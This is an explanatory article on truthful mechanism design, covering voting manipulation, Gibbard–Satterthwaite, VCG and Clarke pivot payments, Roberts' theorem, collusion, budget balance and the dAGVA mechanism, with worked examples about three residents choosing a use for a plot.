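# Truthful mechanisms that use payments (VCG and dAGVA), and what quasilinear utility rules out in voting and software

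## Group decisions and the problem of honest reporting

Mechanism design is the part of game theory that studies rules for group decisions when each participant has private information about what they want. Examples include elections, auctions and a town's decision about whether to pay for a bridge. The rules turn participants' reports into one decision, and a participant can often get a better result by reporting something false. Paul Samuelson, writing in 1954 about public goods such as clean air, thought this problem had no full solution, because each person gains by pretending to care less about a shared project than they do. Leonid Hurwicz opened the way to a general treatment in 1960 by describing institutions as systems for exchanging messages. In 1972 he added the idea of incentive compatibility, which means that telling the truth serves each participant's own interest under the rules.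 *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the economics prize that Hurwicz shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, traces this history.

The best-known truthful mechanisms use payments. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms and the dAGVA mechanism charge or pay participants so that honest reporting is in their interest. Both depend on quasilinear utility, a strong assumption about how people value money. Economists make this assumption because honest reporting is very hard to secure without money.

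### Three residents and a plot of land

Ann, Ben and Cat have to agree on whether to turn an empty plot in their street into a park, a library or a car park. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to each of them, in dollars.

| | Park | Library | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Cat | 10 | 0 | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 70 | 55 |

Suppose they vote on the options two at a time. Ann and Cat prefer the park to the library, Ann and Ben prefer the library to the car park, and Ben and Cat prefer the car park to the park. The majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the group chooses, two of the three would rather have another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this possibility in 1785, and Nisan begins his account of the subject in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* with a cycle of the same form.

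Plurality voting avoids the circle. Each resident names one option, the option with the most votes wins, and the residents agree beforehand that the car park wins any tie. If all three vote honestly, each option gets one vote and the car park wins, which is Ann's worst outcome. But if Ann votes for the library, it gets two votes and wins, and she ends up with 30 instead of 0. Game theorists call it manipulation when someone reports false preferences to get an outcome they truly prefer.

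By luck, Ann's false vote moved the group from the option with the lowest total value to the one with the highest. If she valued the library at 1 instead of 30, her ranking and her reason to vote for the library would stay the same, but the library's total would fall to 41 and her false vote would produce the worst of the three outcomes.

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give several reasons to worry about strategic voting, though they acknowledge that some writers see nothing wrong with it. An option that most people like can lose because nobody realises how popular it is, and afterwards nobody finds out. Well-informed voters get more out of their votes than others do. Voters spend effort working out how to vote, and if they all do it equally well, that effort is wasted. Conitzer and Sandholm pointed out in *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002) that software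 makes the problem worse, since an expert needs to write a manipulative reporting program only once and can then copy it to any number of users.

If the residents wrote down their honest values and took the option with the highest total, they would get the library. Cat would get nothing from it, however, and she can write 60 instead of 35 for the car park, which raises its total to 80. Ann can respond by writing 100 for the park. The rule sets no limit on the numbers residents can write.

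### Mechanisms and two kinds of truthfulness

An *outcome* is one of the options the group can choose. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns the participants' reports into an outcome and, if the rule allows them, payments. A participant's *type* is their private information about their own preferences, so Ann's type is her row of the table. *Social welfare* is the sum of the participants' values for an outcome, shown in the bottom row of the table. Designers usually aim to maximise social welfare, as VCG and dAGVA do, but they may pursue other goals, such as revenue.

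In the set-up of Conitzer and Sandholm, everybody knows which types are possible and how likely each is, and only the participant knows their own. Write $\theta_i$ for participant $i$'s true type, $\theta_{-i}$ for the types that the others report, $o(\cdot)$ for the outcome the mechanism produces and $u_i$ for $i$'s utility. The mechanism is *dominant-strategy truthful* if, for every participant, every true type, every set of reports by the others and every false report $\hat\theta_i$,

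$$u_i(\theta_i, o(\theta_i, \theta_{-i})) \ge u_i(\theta_i, o(\hat\theta_i, \theta_{-i})).$$

Honesty is then the best choice whatever the others do. The weaker property, *Bayesian truthfulness*, requires the same inequality to hold only on average over the others' types, assuming the others are honest.

Plurality voting fails the first test, as Ann's case shows, but it can pass the second. Suppose Ann doesn't know how Ben and Cat will vote. Her vote matters only if theirs differ. If they split between the park and the library, she loses 20 by voting for the library instead of the park. If they split between the park and the car park, she loses 50, because her library vote creates a tie. If they split between the library and the car park, she gains 30. When Ben and Cat are each equally likely to favour any of the three options, all three splits are equally likely, so Ann does better on average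 by voting honestly, since the possible losses total 70 and the possible gain is 30. Honest voting is also best on average for any other resident, whatever their ranking, so plurality voting is Bayesian truthful under those odds.

This no longer holds if the odds change. If Ann is sure that Ben will vote for the library, and thinks Cat will vote for either the car park or the park, she does better to lie when the chance that Cat votes for the car park is above 40%. By contrast, Conitzer and Sandholm note that dominant-strategy truthfulness doesn't rely on anyone knowing the odds, and that it gives a participant reason to be honest even when the others behave irrationally.

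### The revelation principle

A designer doesn't have to accept manipulation to get the results of a rule that people manipulate. Conitzer and Sandholm describe how to turn any mechanism, however much people manipulate it, into one that produces the same results from honest reports. They add an interface layer between the participants and the original mechanism. Each participant tells the layer their type, and the layer works out what report that participant would have made strategically and submits it to the original mechanism.

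In the earlier example, Ann is sure of Ben's vote and thinks Cat will probably vote for the car park. She tells the layer that she likes the park best and the library second, and the layer votes for the library on her behalf. She has no reason to lie, because a false report could only make the layer cast a vote that she could have cast herself under the old rule and chose not to. The outcome is the same as under the old rule. This is the *revelation principle*: whatever a mechanism achieves when its participants play strategically, some truthful mechanism achieves too. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and several researchers extended it to the Bayesian case over the following years. The new mechanism is dominant-strategy truthful if the strategies in the original were best whatever the others did, and Bayesian truthful if they were best only on average.

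The revelation principle has limits. The original mechanism may have several equilibria, that is, several combinations of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that participants may settle on a bad one. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, points out that the argument can fail when a person's strategic message depends on other people's types as well as their own. Conitzer and Walsh object that the principle assumes participants can compute their best strategies. When they can't, some untruthful mechanisms do strictly better than every truthful one. The principle can still be used to prove that a result is impossible for ideally strategic participants, because if no truthful mechanism can reach it in dominant strategies, no indirect one can either.

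### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Consider a rule that takes a ranking of the alternatives from each voter and names one winner. Suppose that

- at least three alternatives are attainable, meaning that each of them wins under some set of ballots;
- voters may hold and submit any ranking;
- the rule is deterministic, so that chance plays no part.

Then the rule is dominant-strategy truthful if and only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their first choice however the others vote. The philosopher Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently, publishing in 1973 and 1975. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) contains the theorem in this "if and only if" form for voters who rank the alternatives without ties.

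An outcome is attainable only if the rule can select it, so the theorem doesn't apply to a rule that lists ten names on the ballot but only ever elects one of two of them. A rule is open to manipulation if somebody gains by lying under at least one set of preferences. The theorem doesn't establish how often that happens in real elections.

Asking voters for numbers instead of rankings doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) derives the voting result from a more general theorem that covers games of any form, with any kind of message. The theorem shows that only trivial games guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever the players' preferences.

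Nisan derives the theorem from an older one by Kenneth Arrow about rules that turn voters' rankings into a single ranking for the group. Arrow required that the group adopt any ranking all voters share, and that the group's order of any two alternatives depend only on how the voters order those two. With three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship satisfies both requirements.

If nobody can manipulate a voting rule, then whenever one voter's change of ballot changes the winner from *a* to *b*, the old ballot must have ranked *a* above *b* and the new one *b* above *a*. Otherwise, a voter whose true ranking matched one of the two ballots would gain by submitting the other. We can use such a rule to build a group ranking. We compare *a* and *b* by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and seeing which wins.

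Either *a* or *b* has to win when every voter ranks them on top. Because *a* is attainable, some set of ballots elects it. Suppose the voters switch one by one from those ballots to the ones with *a* and *b* on top. The win could pass to a third alternative only if a new ballot put that alternative above *a* or *b*, and none does. Similar steps show that the resulting group ranking has no cycles and meets both of Arrow's conditions. By Arrow's theorem, the ranking has a dictator, and the dictator's favourite wins the original vote.

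The three residents' preferences show why majority voting can't supply such a ranking. A majority prefers the park to the library, the library to the car park, and the car park to the park. A rule that nobody can manipulate always yields a ranking without cycles, so no such rule can match the majority's preference on every pair.

### Which conditions could give way

With only two alternatives, majority voting is dominant-strategy truthful, but it doesn't always choose the one with the highest total value. If the residents rule out the car park, Ann and Cat honestly vote for the park and it wins, even though the park is worth 60 in total and the library 70. Ben values the library 40 more than the park, while Ann and Cat together value the park only 30 more than the library, but votes don't record the size of these differences.

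The other conditions can also be relaxed. If everyone's preferences follow a common scale, such as left to right in politics, some sensible rules are truthful. Allowing chance adds more truthful rules, but Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, found that it adds only a few. One is to pick a ballot at random and follow it, and the others are not much more attractive. A designer can also settle for Bayesian truthfulness, which depends on known probabilities.

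Payments relax the condition that people might rank the options in any order. A mechanism that can charge people chooses both an outcome and a set of payments, and some rankings of these combinations can be ruled out. For example, nobody who cares only about the outcome and their own money prefers paying $20 for the library to paying $10 for it.

A *side payment*, or transfer, is money that a participant pays or receives as part of the mechanism, apart from the outcome. *Budget balance* means that these payments sum to zero across the participants. *Voluntary participation* means that nobody does worse by taking part than by staying out. *Quasilinear utility* means that a participant's welfare is

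$$u_i = v_i(\text{outcome}) + m_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the value of the outcome to them and $m_i$ is the money they receive, negative if they pay.

This formula greatly restricts the possible rankings. Three numbers, 50, 30 and 0, determine how Ann ranks every combination of an outcome and a payment. She would accept the library instead of the park for anything over $20, whether she was initially paying nothing or $1,000. This regularity allows VCG mechanisms to make honesty a dominant strategy by charging each person for the loss their report imposes on everyone else.

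*Social Choice for Agents with General Utilities*, by Ma, Meir and Parkes, assumes that people would rather pay less, but not that their utility is quasilinear. It considers deterministic mechanisms that never pay the participants and that, when everyone has the same favourite, choose it and charge nothing. Under this weaker assumption, with two participants and at least three alternatives, the only dominant-strategy truthful mechanism of this kind is a dictatorship.

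## The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms

The Columbia economist William Vickrey worked out the first payments of this kind in 1961. His paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* describes a hypothetical public agency that buys the whole supply of a commodity from its producers and sells it to consumers. To find the right quantity, the agency needs to know the producers' costs and the consumers' values, but traders who can influence the price have a reason to misstate them. For each successive unit, the agency therefore pays a producer the price at which the market would have settled if that producer had stopped at that unit. A producer who exaggerates their costs sells too little and forgoes profit, and one who understates them has to supply some units at a loss.

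Vickrey doubted that anyone would adopt the scheme, because the agency would pay out more than it took in and producers could get better terms by merging. He thought the sale of a single object was more promising. If the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, a bidder's own bid determines whether they win but not the price they pay, so they do best to bid what the object is worth to them.

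The same idea works for public goods. Clarke's *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971) proposed that society assign each person a share of the cost in advance, then ask everyone how much they value each possible quantity. Each person pays a fixed charge, which their own report cannot change, plus a variable charge that reflects how far their report moves the quantity. The contributions always cover the cost of supply and usually exceed it.

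Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considered a conglomerate whose head makes decisions that affect all its units. Only the units' managers know their own prospects, and a manager may gain by sending the head false information. The head could pay managers a wage for doing the right thing, but would then need to know what the right thing was. Paying them a share of the company's profit doesn't require that knowledge, but everyone then shares the loss from one manager's bad decision. Groves found pay rules that need no extra information and still make accurate reporting best for each manager. Each manager keeps the unit's own profit and also receives a sum that depends on what the other managers report about theirs. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979), in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, add that Groves's rules are identical to a "compensation principle" that Smets proposed in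 the same year as Groves.

### The payments and the proof

Write $\hat v_i(x)$ for the value that participant $i$ reports for outcome $x$, and $x^*$ for the outcome with the highest reported total. A VCG mechanism chooses $x^*$ and gives participant $i$ the amount

$$m_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x^*) - h_i(\hat v_{-i}),$$

where $h_i$ can be any function of the other participants' reports. Each participant thus receives what the others say the chosen outcome is worth to them, minus an amount that only the others' reports determine.

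To see why honesty is best, suppose that $i$'s true values are $v_i$. Whatever $i$ reports, their utility is

$$u_i = v_i(x^*) + \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x^*) - h_i(\hat v_{-i}).$$

Participant $i$ has no influence on $h_i$, so they want the outcome that maximises the rest of the expression, which is their own true value plus the values the others report. The mechanism maximises the total of all the reports. If $i$ reports $v_i$, the mechanism therefore maximises what $i$ wants to maximise, and a false report cannot lead to a better outcome for them. This holds even if the others lie, so honesty is a dominant strategy. The proof depends on quasilinear utility, because it treats $40 in cash as a perfect substitute for $40 of somebody else's value.

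The simplest choice is to set every $h_i$ to zero, but this requires a large subsidy. Ann, Ben and Cat value the library at 30, 40 and 0, so Ann would receive 40, Ben 30 and Cat 70. Someone outside the street would have to pay $140 for the residents to get a library worth $70 to them.

The *pivot payment*, or Clarke tax, avoids this by setting $h_i$ to the highest total that the others could reach on their own. Participant $i$ then pays

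$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x) - \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x^*),$$

which is the loss that $i$'s report imposes on everyone else. Someone whose report doesn't change the outcome pays nothing, and someone whose report does change it is *pivotal*. Some writers use the name "VCG" only for the version with pivot payments.

Vickrey's auction is a special case in which the possible outcomes are the different people who could get the object. The highest bidder keeps the second-highest bidder from getting it, so the highest bidder's pivot payment equals the second-highest bid. The losing bidders don't change the outcome, so they pay nothing.

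### The three residents

If all three residents report honestly, the library wins with a total value of 70. Without Ann, Ben and Cat would choose the car park, which is worth 55 to them together. The library is worth 40 to them, so Ann pays the difference of 15. Without Ben, Ann and Cat would choose the park, which is worth 60 to them. The library is worth 30 to them, so Ben pays 30. Without Cat, Ann and Ben would still choose the library, so Cat pays nothing.

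The same calculation gives each resident a price for each outcome, and that price depends only on the other two residents' reports. The table shows each resident's value minus that price.

| | Park | Library | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 − 45 = 5 | 30 − 15 = 15 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Ben | 0 − 0 = 0 | 40 − 30 = 10 | 20 − 25 = −5 |
| Cat | 10 − 20 = −10 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 35 − 50 = −15 |

Ann likes the park best and can still force it by reporting a large enough number, but she would pay 45 and be left with 5 instead of 15. Cat can still force the car park by reporting 60 for it, as she could when the residents just added up their reports, but now she would pay 50 for something worth 35 to her. At these prices the library is the best choice for all three, including Cat, who gets nothing from it.

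### Efficiency, participation and deficits

When everyone reports honestly, a VCG mechanism always picks the outcome with the highest total value. This requires *private values*, meaning that what an outcome is worth to one person doesn't depend on what somebody else knows. That assumption would fail if Ben knew that the soil was contaminated and Ann would value the park less if she knew it too. *Efficient Auctions* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2000) extends the VCG auctions to such cases when a single number can summarise each buyer's information. When a buyer's information has several dimensions, no auction is efficient in general.

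Pivot payments also give voluntary participation. A resident's utility after payment is the best total for the whole group minus the best total for the others. This is 70 − 55 = 15 for Ann, 70 − 60 = 10 for Ben and 70 − 70 = 0 for Cat. It can't be negative if nobody places a negative value on any outcome. The lecture notes *Mechanisms with Payments* state this condition. If Cat valued the library at −5 because of the traffic, it would still win with 65. She would pay nothing but end up 5 worse off than if the plot had stayed empty, though no worse off than if Ann and Ben had decided without her. In general, if the others would choose outcome $b$ without resident $i$, the group's best total is at least as high as its total at $b$, so taking part gives $i$ a utility of at least $v_i(b)$.

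In a public choice like this one, the mechanism never runs a deficit either, because the others can't do better than their own best outcome, so no pivot payment is negative. This requires that the others could choose the same outcomes without the person whose payment is being calculated. It fails when a participant supplies something the others need, as Vickrey's producers did. The lecture slides *Advanced Mechanism Design* show how much the buyer can end up paying. Suppose a route consists of ten stretches with ten different owners, each with a cost of 10, and the only other route costs 110. Each owner has to receive 20, since the total cost would be 110 without them and the other nine stretches cost 90. The buyer therefore pays 200 for a route that costs 100, even though the other route costs 110.

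### Why the payments must take this form

A designer can choose only $h_i$. Theodore Groves and Martin Loeb proved in 1975 that these payments are enough for truthfulness, and Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that an efficient mechanism can't be dominant-strategy truthful without them. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet present both results as one theorem.

Ann's case shows why. When Ben's and Cat's reports are fixed, Ann's payment can depend on her own report only through the outcome, because otherwise she would pick whichever report gets the same outcome for the lowest payment. She therefore faces one price for each outcome. Ben and Cat together value the library 30 more than the park, so an efficient mechanism has to choose the park over the library exactly when Ann values the park at least 30 more. She will report honestly both above and below that threshold only if the park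 costs her exactly 30 more than the library. In the table, she pays 45 for the park and 15 for the library. The same reasoning fixes the price difference between any two outcomes. The rest of the payment is a lump sum, $h_i$, that can depend only on the others' reports.

The argument works only if Ann's possible values vary continuously. If they all had to be multiples of 50, many price differences would separate the cases equally well. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that the result still holds under many other restrictions on people's values. *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Apt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) relies on a general result of this kind for two common settings, auctions of identical items and public projects.

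### Roberts' theorem

A designer might want to help whoever does worst rather than maximize the total, and so choose the outcome whose least satisfied participant is as satisfied as possible. No payments can make this rule truthful. Suppose Dan and Eve are choosing between two flats, and Eve values flat A at 10 and flat B at 5. If Dan values A at 8 and B at 100, the rule picks A, because the lower value is 8 for A and 5 for B. If Dan values them at 4 and 50, the rule picks B, because the lower values are 4 and 5. In the first case, B is worth 92 more to Dan than A, so he will report 4 and 50 unless B costs him at least 92 more. In the second case, B is worth only 46 more to him, so at those prices he will report 8 and 100 to get A.

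Payments can make a rule truthful only if, whenever one person's change of report moves the outcome from A to B, that person's reported value for B has risen relative to A or at least hasn't fallen. *Mechanisms with Payments* gives this condition under the name *weak monotonicity*. In 1979 Kevin Roberts proved how little it leaves when people's values are unrestricted. Suppose that

- at least three outcomes are attainable;
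- each participant may attach any number at all to each outcome;
- the mechanism is deterministic.

Then every dominant-strategy truthful mechanism chooses the outcome that maximises

$$c_x + \sum_i w_i v_i(x),$$

where the designer fixes a weight $w_i$ for each person and a bonus $c_x$ for each outcome before anyone reports. The literature calls such a rule an *affine maximiser*. It is a VCG mechanism with some participants counting for more than others and some outcomes getting a head start.

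If Cat's values count double, for example, the totals become 70 for the park, 70 for the library and 90 for the car park, so the car park wins. Cat pays the loss she imposes on Ann and Ben divided by her weight, which is (70 − 20) / 2 = 25, for a car park worth 35 to her. Ann and Ben pay nothing. If everyone but Cat has a weight of zero, she is a dictator.

*Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) treats this as the quasilinear counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Only dictatorships are truthful without payments, but payments let the designer use any set of weights, including equal ones. They still don't allow the worst-off rule or a majority vote on each pair of options. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends the result to some preferences that aren't quasilinear.

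The theorem assumes that people may attach any number to any outcome, which is a demanding condition. A bidder in an auction usually cares only about what they get, and so places the same value on every outcome in which someone else wins. *Advanced Mechanism Design* notes that restricting preferences allows more truthful rules. The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two outcomes.

### Collusion and false identities

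The proof of truthfulness considers one person at a time, but two people can do much better by coordinating. If Ann and Ben each add 100 to their report for the library, it wins with 270. Ann's 130 or Ben's 140 would be enough without the other, so neither person is pivotal and neither pays anything. Ann's gain rises from 15 to 30 and Ben's from 10 to 40. They don't need a contract, because once Ben has reported 140, Ann gains nothing by returning to her honest report.

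This agreement leaves the library in place, but others would replace it. If Ann and Cat each add 100 to their reported value for the park, the park wins, although it is worth only 60 in total, and they get 50 and 10 for free. Ben and Cat can get the car park in the same way, for gains of 20 and 35. Ann would do best to team up with Cat, Cat with Ben, and Ben with Ann, so the residents' choice of partners forms a cycle, as their majority vote did.

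Clarke concluded that nobody in a large group would go to the trouble of organising a deal to reduce their contributions to a public good, and that any deals people did make wouldn't change its quantity. By colluding, participants could save the amount by which their contributions exceed the good's cost. He calculated that with more than ten participants, and a typical gap of 10% between the price assigned to a person and the price implied by the others' reports, this excess is at most 0.05% of the cost. His estimate is for a good whose quantity can vary smoothly. In an all-or-nothing choice like the one about the plot, a deal can save the colluders everything they would have paid and can also change the outcome.

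One person can avoid paying by participating under two names. In an example from *Advanced Mechanism Design*, one participant would gain 100 from a road and another would gain 90 from leaving it unbuilt. The road is built, and its supporter pays 90. If the supporter registers as two people who each report 100, neither is pivotal, so the supporter pays nothing.

### Money that leaves the group

The residents have a more basic problem, even if everyone is honest and nobody colludes. Ann and Ben pay a total of 45, so the three residents keep only 25 of the library's value of 70. If the council had built any of the three options without asking anybody, they would have kept at least 55.

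If a seller receives the payments, as in an ordinary auction, the money isn't lost. But there is no seller when neighbours choose what to do with a plot or airlines exchange take-off slots (an example from Apt and colleagues). In those cases, the money has to go somewhere that doesn't benefit the participants.

The residents can't share the 45 equally without giving Ann a reason to misreport. Each would get 15 back if everyone were truthful. If Ann reported 59 for the park instead of 50, the library would still win, by 70 to 69, and she would still pay 15. But Ben would now appear to be depriving the others of a park worth 69 to them, so his payment would rise from 30 to 39. The total would grow to 54 and Ann's share to 18. *Advanced Mechanism Design* points out that even giving the money to a charity the participants care about would distort their reports.

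No choice of $h_i$ solves this in general. Adding up the VCG payments for $n$ participants shows that the budget balances only if the $h_i$ sum to $n - 1$ times the group's best total. Take two neighbours deciding whether to put up a free street lamp, which each of them values at either +10 or −10. The best total is 20 if both want the lamp. Otherwise it is 0, because the neighbours either don't put it up or gain nothing from it on balance. With two people, the two $h_i$ have to add up to this total. Write $h_1(+)$ for the amount that applies to the first neighbour when the second wants the lamp, and so on. Balance requires

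$$h_1(+) + h_2(+) = 20, \qquad h_1(-) + h_2(-) = 0,$$
$$h_1(+) + h_2(-) = 0, \qquad h_1(-) + h_2(+) = 0.$$

The two equations on the top line add up to 20 and the two on the bottom line add up to 0, but both sums contain the same four terms, so no VCG mechanism can balance the budget here. Where VCG mechanisms are the only efficient and dominant-strategy truthful ones, no mechanism with both properties can balance it.

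D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet mention an exception, a special quadratic form of utility for which the payments can balance. They also report Green and Laffont's finding that, for choices between two options, the expected imbalance can become negligible as the group grows if people's values are random draws from a continuous distribution. A large group may therefore expect to lose little money, though this doesn't rule out a large loss for a particular set of values.

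### Returning part of the money

A rebate preserves the incentive to report truthfully if it doesn't depend on the recipient's own report. Martin Bailey in 1997 and Ruggiero Cavallo in 2006 used this to return some of the payments. Cavallo's rule gives each of the $n$ participants $1/n$ of the smallest total of VCG payments that could result from any report that participant could make, holding the others' reports fixed. The actual total is never below any of these minimums, so the rebates never exceed the money collected.

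The rule works well when the participants are competing for a single item. In *Endogenous shareholding auctions*, Mackenzie and Trudeau (2026) show that, with $n$ participants, the winner pays the second-highest bid, the two highest bidders each get back $1/n$ of the third-highest bid, and everyone else gets $1/n$ of the second-highest. With bids of 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60, the winner pays 90. The top two get 16 each and the other three get 18 each, so the participants get back 86 of the 90. Oddly, the second-highest bidder gets less than the third-highest and may envy them.

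For Ann, Ben and Cat, the rule returns nothing. Ann's rebate depends on the smallest total payment that any report of hers could have produced. If she had reported a very large value for the car park, which is Ben and Cat's joint favourite, nobody would have been pivotal and the total would have been zero. The same is true of Ben with the park and Cat with the library. A participant's rebate is zero whenever they can report a large enough value for whatever the others prefer. Apt and colleagues found that rebates vanish in this way in many settings.

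They also proved the stronger result that, when the costs of a public project fall equally on everyone, no other VCG mechanism that avoids deficits collects less than the pivot mechanism in some cases without collecting more in others. A designer can still reduce payments in the worst cases by accepting larger ones elsewhere, and most later work has pursued that aim. For auctions of several identical items, Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer worked out the rebates with the best worst-case guarantee, and Hervé Moulin independently derived the same mechanism for bidders who want one item each. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to search for rebate rules in such auctions that return as much as possible on average.

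Public projects proved harder. The standard test case is a yes-or-no project such as a bridge, which each person values at anything from zero to its full cost. If the group doesn't build it, each person keeps an equal share of the cost. Researchers judge a mechanism by the share of the best possible total welfare that the group is certain to keep after payments. For three people, the best mechanism guarantees two thirds. Naroditskiy and colleagues conjectured in 2012 that the guarantee could approach 100% as the group grows, but for arbitrary values the best known mechanism guaranteed only about half.

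Guo (2026) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* that the guarantee can approach 100%. To balance the budget exactly, each person's charge would have to depend on how far the reported total falls short of the cost. That shortfall depends on the person's own report, which their charge must not use. Guo's mechanism estimates the shortfall by replacing the missing report with one drawn from the other people's reports and averaging over all possible draws. The estimate is slightly wrong, so the mechanism estimates the error the same way, then the error in that estimate, and so on. Finally, it adds a surcharge to each person's payment, again based only on the others' reports, to cover any remaining deficit.

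The share of welfare lost shrinks at least in proportion to $1/\log\log n$, which is extremely slow, since $\log\log n$ is about 2.6 for a million people and about 3.1 for eight billion. The theorem therefore shows what is possible in the limit but guarantees little for a town. The mechanism also doesn't guarantee voluntary participation.

A group can keep all its money if it gives up some efficiency. Green and Laffont suggested choosing one participant at random, letting the others decide with pivot payments, and giving that participant the proceeds. The chosen person has no say in the decision, so receiving the money doesn't affect anyone's incentives. If the residents did this, leaving out Ann would lead to the car park, leaving out Ben to the park and leaving out Cat to the library. The residents would keep an average total of about 62, compared with 25 under the pivot payments. Picking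 one of the three options at random would do equally well here, because each pair of residents happens to favour a different one. In a large group, leaving one person out would seldom change the decision.

When $n$ participants compete for a single item, Green and Laffont's method gives it to the person who values it most with probability $1 - 1/n$. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (Mishra and Sharma, 2018) presents a mechanism that does better with more than eight participants. It is dominant-strategy truthful, balances the budget and does so 92.3% of the time with nine participants and more than 99% of the time with fourteen or more. The dAGVA mechanism achieves both full efficiency and a balanced budget, but it is only Bayesian truthful and requires the designer to know the probability of each type.

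## The dAGVA mechanism

No VCG mechanism could balance the budget for the two neighbours and their street lamp, because the payment that keeps one neighbour honest depends on what the other reports. In 1979, Kenneth Arrow and, independently, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published a way around this problem, which is to pay people for the expected effect of their report on the others instead of its actual effect. Economists call this the dAGVA, AGV or expected-externality mechanism.

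Suppose each neighbour is equally likely to value the lamp at +10 or −10, independently of the other, and that it goes up only if both want it. A neighbour who reports wanting it gives the other an expected gain of 5, because there is an even chance that the other wants it too and gets 10. A neighbour who reports not wanting it gives the other nothing. The mechanism therefore makes the other neighbour pay 5 to anyone who reports wanting the lamp. If they disagree, the one who doesn't want the lamp pays 5 to the one who does, although no lamp goes up. If they agree, neither makes a net payment.

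The budget balances in every case. Someone who wants the lamp expects to gain 7.5 by being honest and to lose 2.5 by lying. Someone who doesn't want it expects to lose 2.5 either way, so honesty is at least as good as lying for both types. Each neighbour's credit depends only on their own report, so the person who pays for it can't change it by lying.

### The formula and the proof

Write $v_j(x, \theta_j)$ for the value of outcome $x$ to participant $j$ when their type is $\theta_j$, and $x^*(r_i, \theta_{-i})$ for the outcome with the highest reported total when $i$ reports $r_i$ and the others report $\theta_{-i}$. The value that the others can expect if $i$ reports $r_i$ and they are honest is

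$$g_i(r_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\Big[\sum_{j \ne i} v_j\big(x^*(r_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta_j\big)\Big].$$

The mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest reported total and gives each of the $n$ participants

$$m_i = g_i(r_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} g_j(r_j).$$

Participant $i$ receives their own credit and pays an equal share of everyone else's.

The payments sum to zero whatever people report, because the other $n-1$ people each pay $1/(n-1)$ of the credit $g_i$ that person $i$ receives.

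For truthfulness, suppose the others are honest and types are independent. Participant $i$ can't influence the others' credits, so their share of these is a constant on average, $c_i$. If $i$'s true type is $\theta_i$, their expected utility from reporting $r_i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\big[v_i(x^*(r_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta_i)\big] + g_i(r_i) - c_i = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\Big[\sum_{j} v_j\big(x^*(r_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta_j\big)\Big] - c_i.$$

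The right-hand side is the group's expected total value, minus a constant. An honest report leads the mechanism to the highest total for every possible $\theta_{-i}$, so no other report can do better on average. The VCG proof holds for each set of the others' reports separately, while this one holds only on average over them. This proof also requires that the probabilities used to calculate $g_i$ match $i$'s own beliefs, whatever type $i$ is.

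Narahari's lecture notes *Bayesian Mechanisms* (2012) show that we can replace the last term of $m_i$ with any other function of the others' reports and honesty remains best. The equal shares are there to balance the budget.

### A buyer and a seller

A seller owns an item that costs them 1 or 5 to give up, and a buyer values it at 2 or 6. The two costs are equally likely, as are the two values, and the seller's cost is independent of the buyer's value. Trade is efficient unless the buyer's value is 2 and the seller's cost is 5.

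If the buyer reports 2, trade happens only when the seller's cost is 1, so the seller's expected cost is 0.5 and the buyer's credit is −0.5. If the buyer reports 6, trade always happens, so the seller's expected cost is 3 and the buyer's credit is −3. If the seller reports a cost of 1, trade always happens, and the seller's credit is 4, the buyer's average value. If the seller reports 5, only a buyer who values the item at 6 gets it, so the buyer's expected value is 3 and so is the seller's credit. With two people, the buyer pays the seller's credit minus their own.

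| | Seller's cost is 1 | Seller's cost is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's value is 2 | Trade, buyer pays 4.5 | No trade, buyer pays 3.5 |
| Buyer's value is 6 | Trade, buyer pays 7 | Trade, buyer pays 6 |

The next table shows what each type expects to gain or lose if the other side is honest.

| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer with value 2 | −3 | −4.5 |
| Buyer with value 6 | −0.5 | −1 |
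| Seller with cost 1 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| Seller with cost 5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

For example, a buyer with value 6 who reports honestly loses 1 if the seller's cost is 1 and breaks even if it is 5. If they report 2 instead, they gain 1.5 in the first case and pay 3.5 without trading in the second. Reporting honestly is better on average for all four types, and the seller always receives what the buyer pays.

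However, a buyer can pay 4.5 for something worth 2 to them, or 3.5 for nothing, and both types of buyer would rather not take part. The seller could pay the buyer a fixed sum to join without changing anyone's incentives, but a buyer with value 2 needs at least 3, and a seller with cost 5 can't afford more than 2.25.

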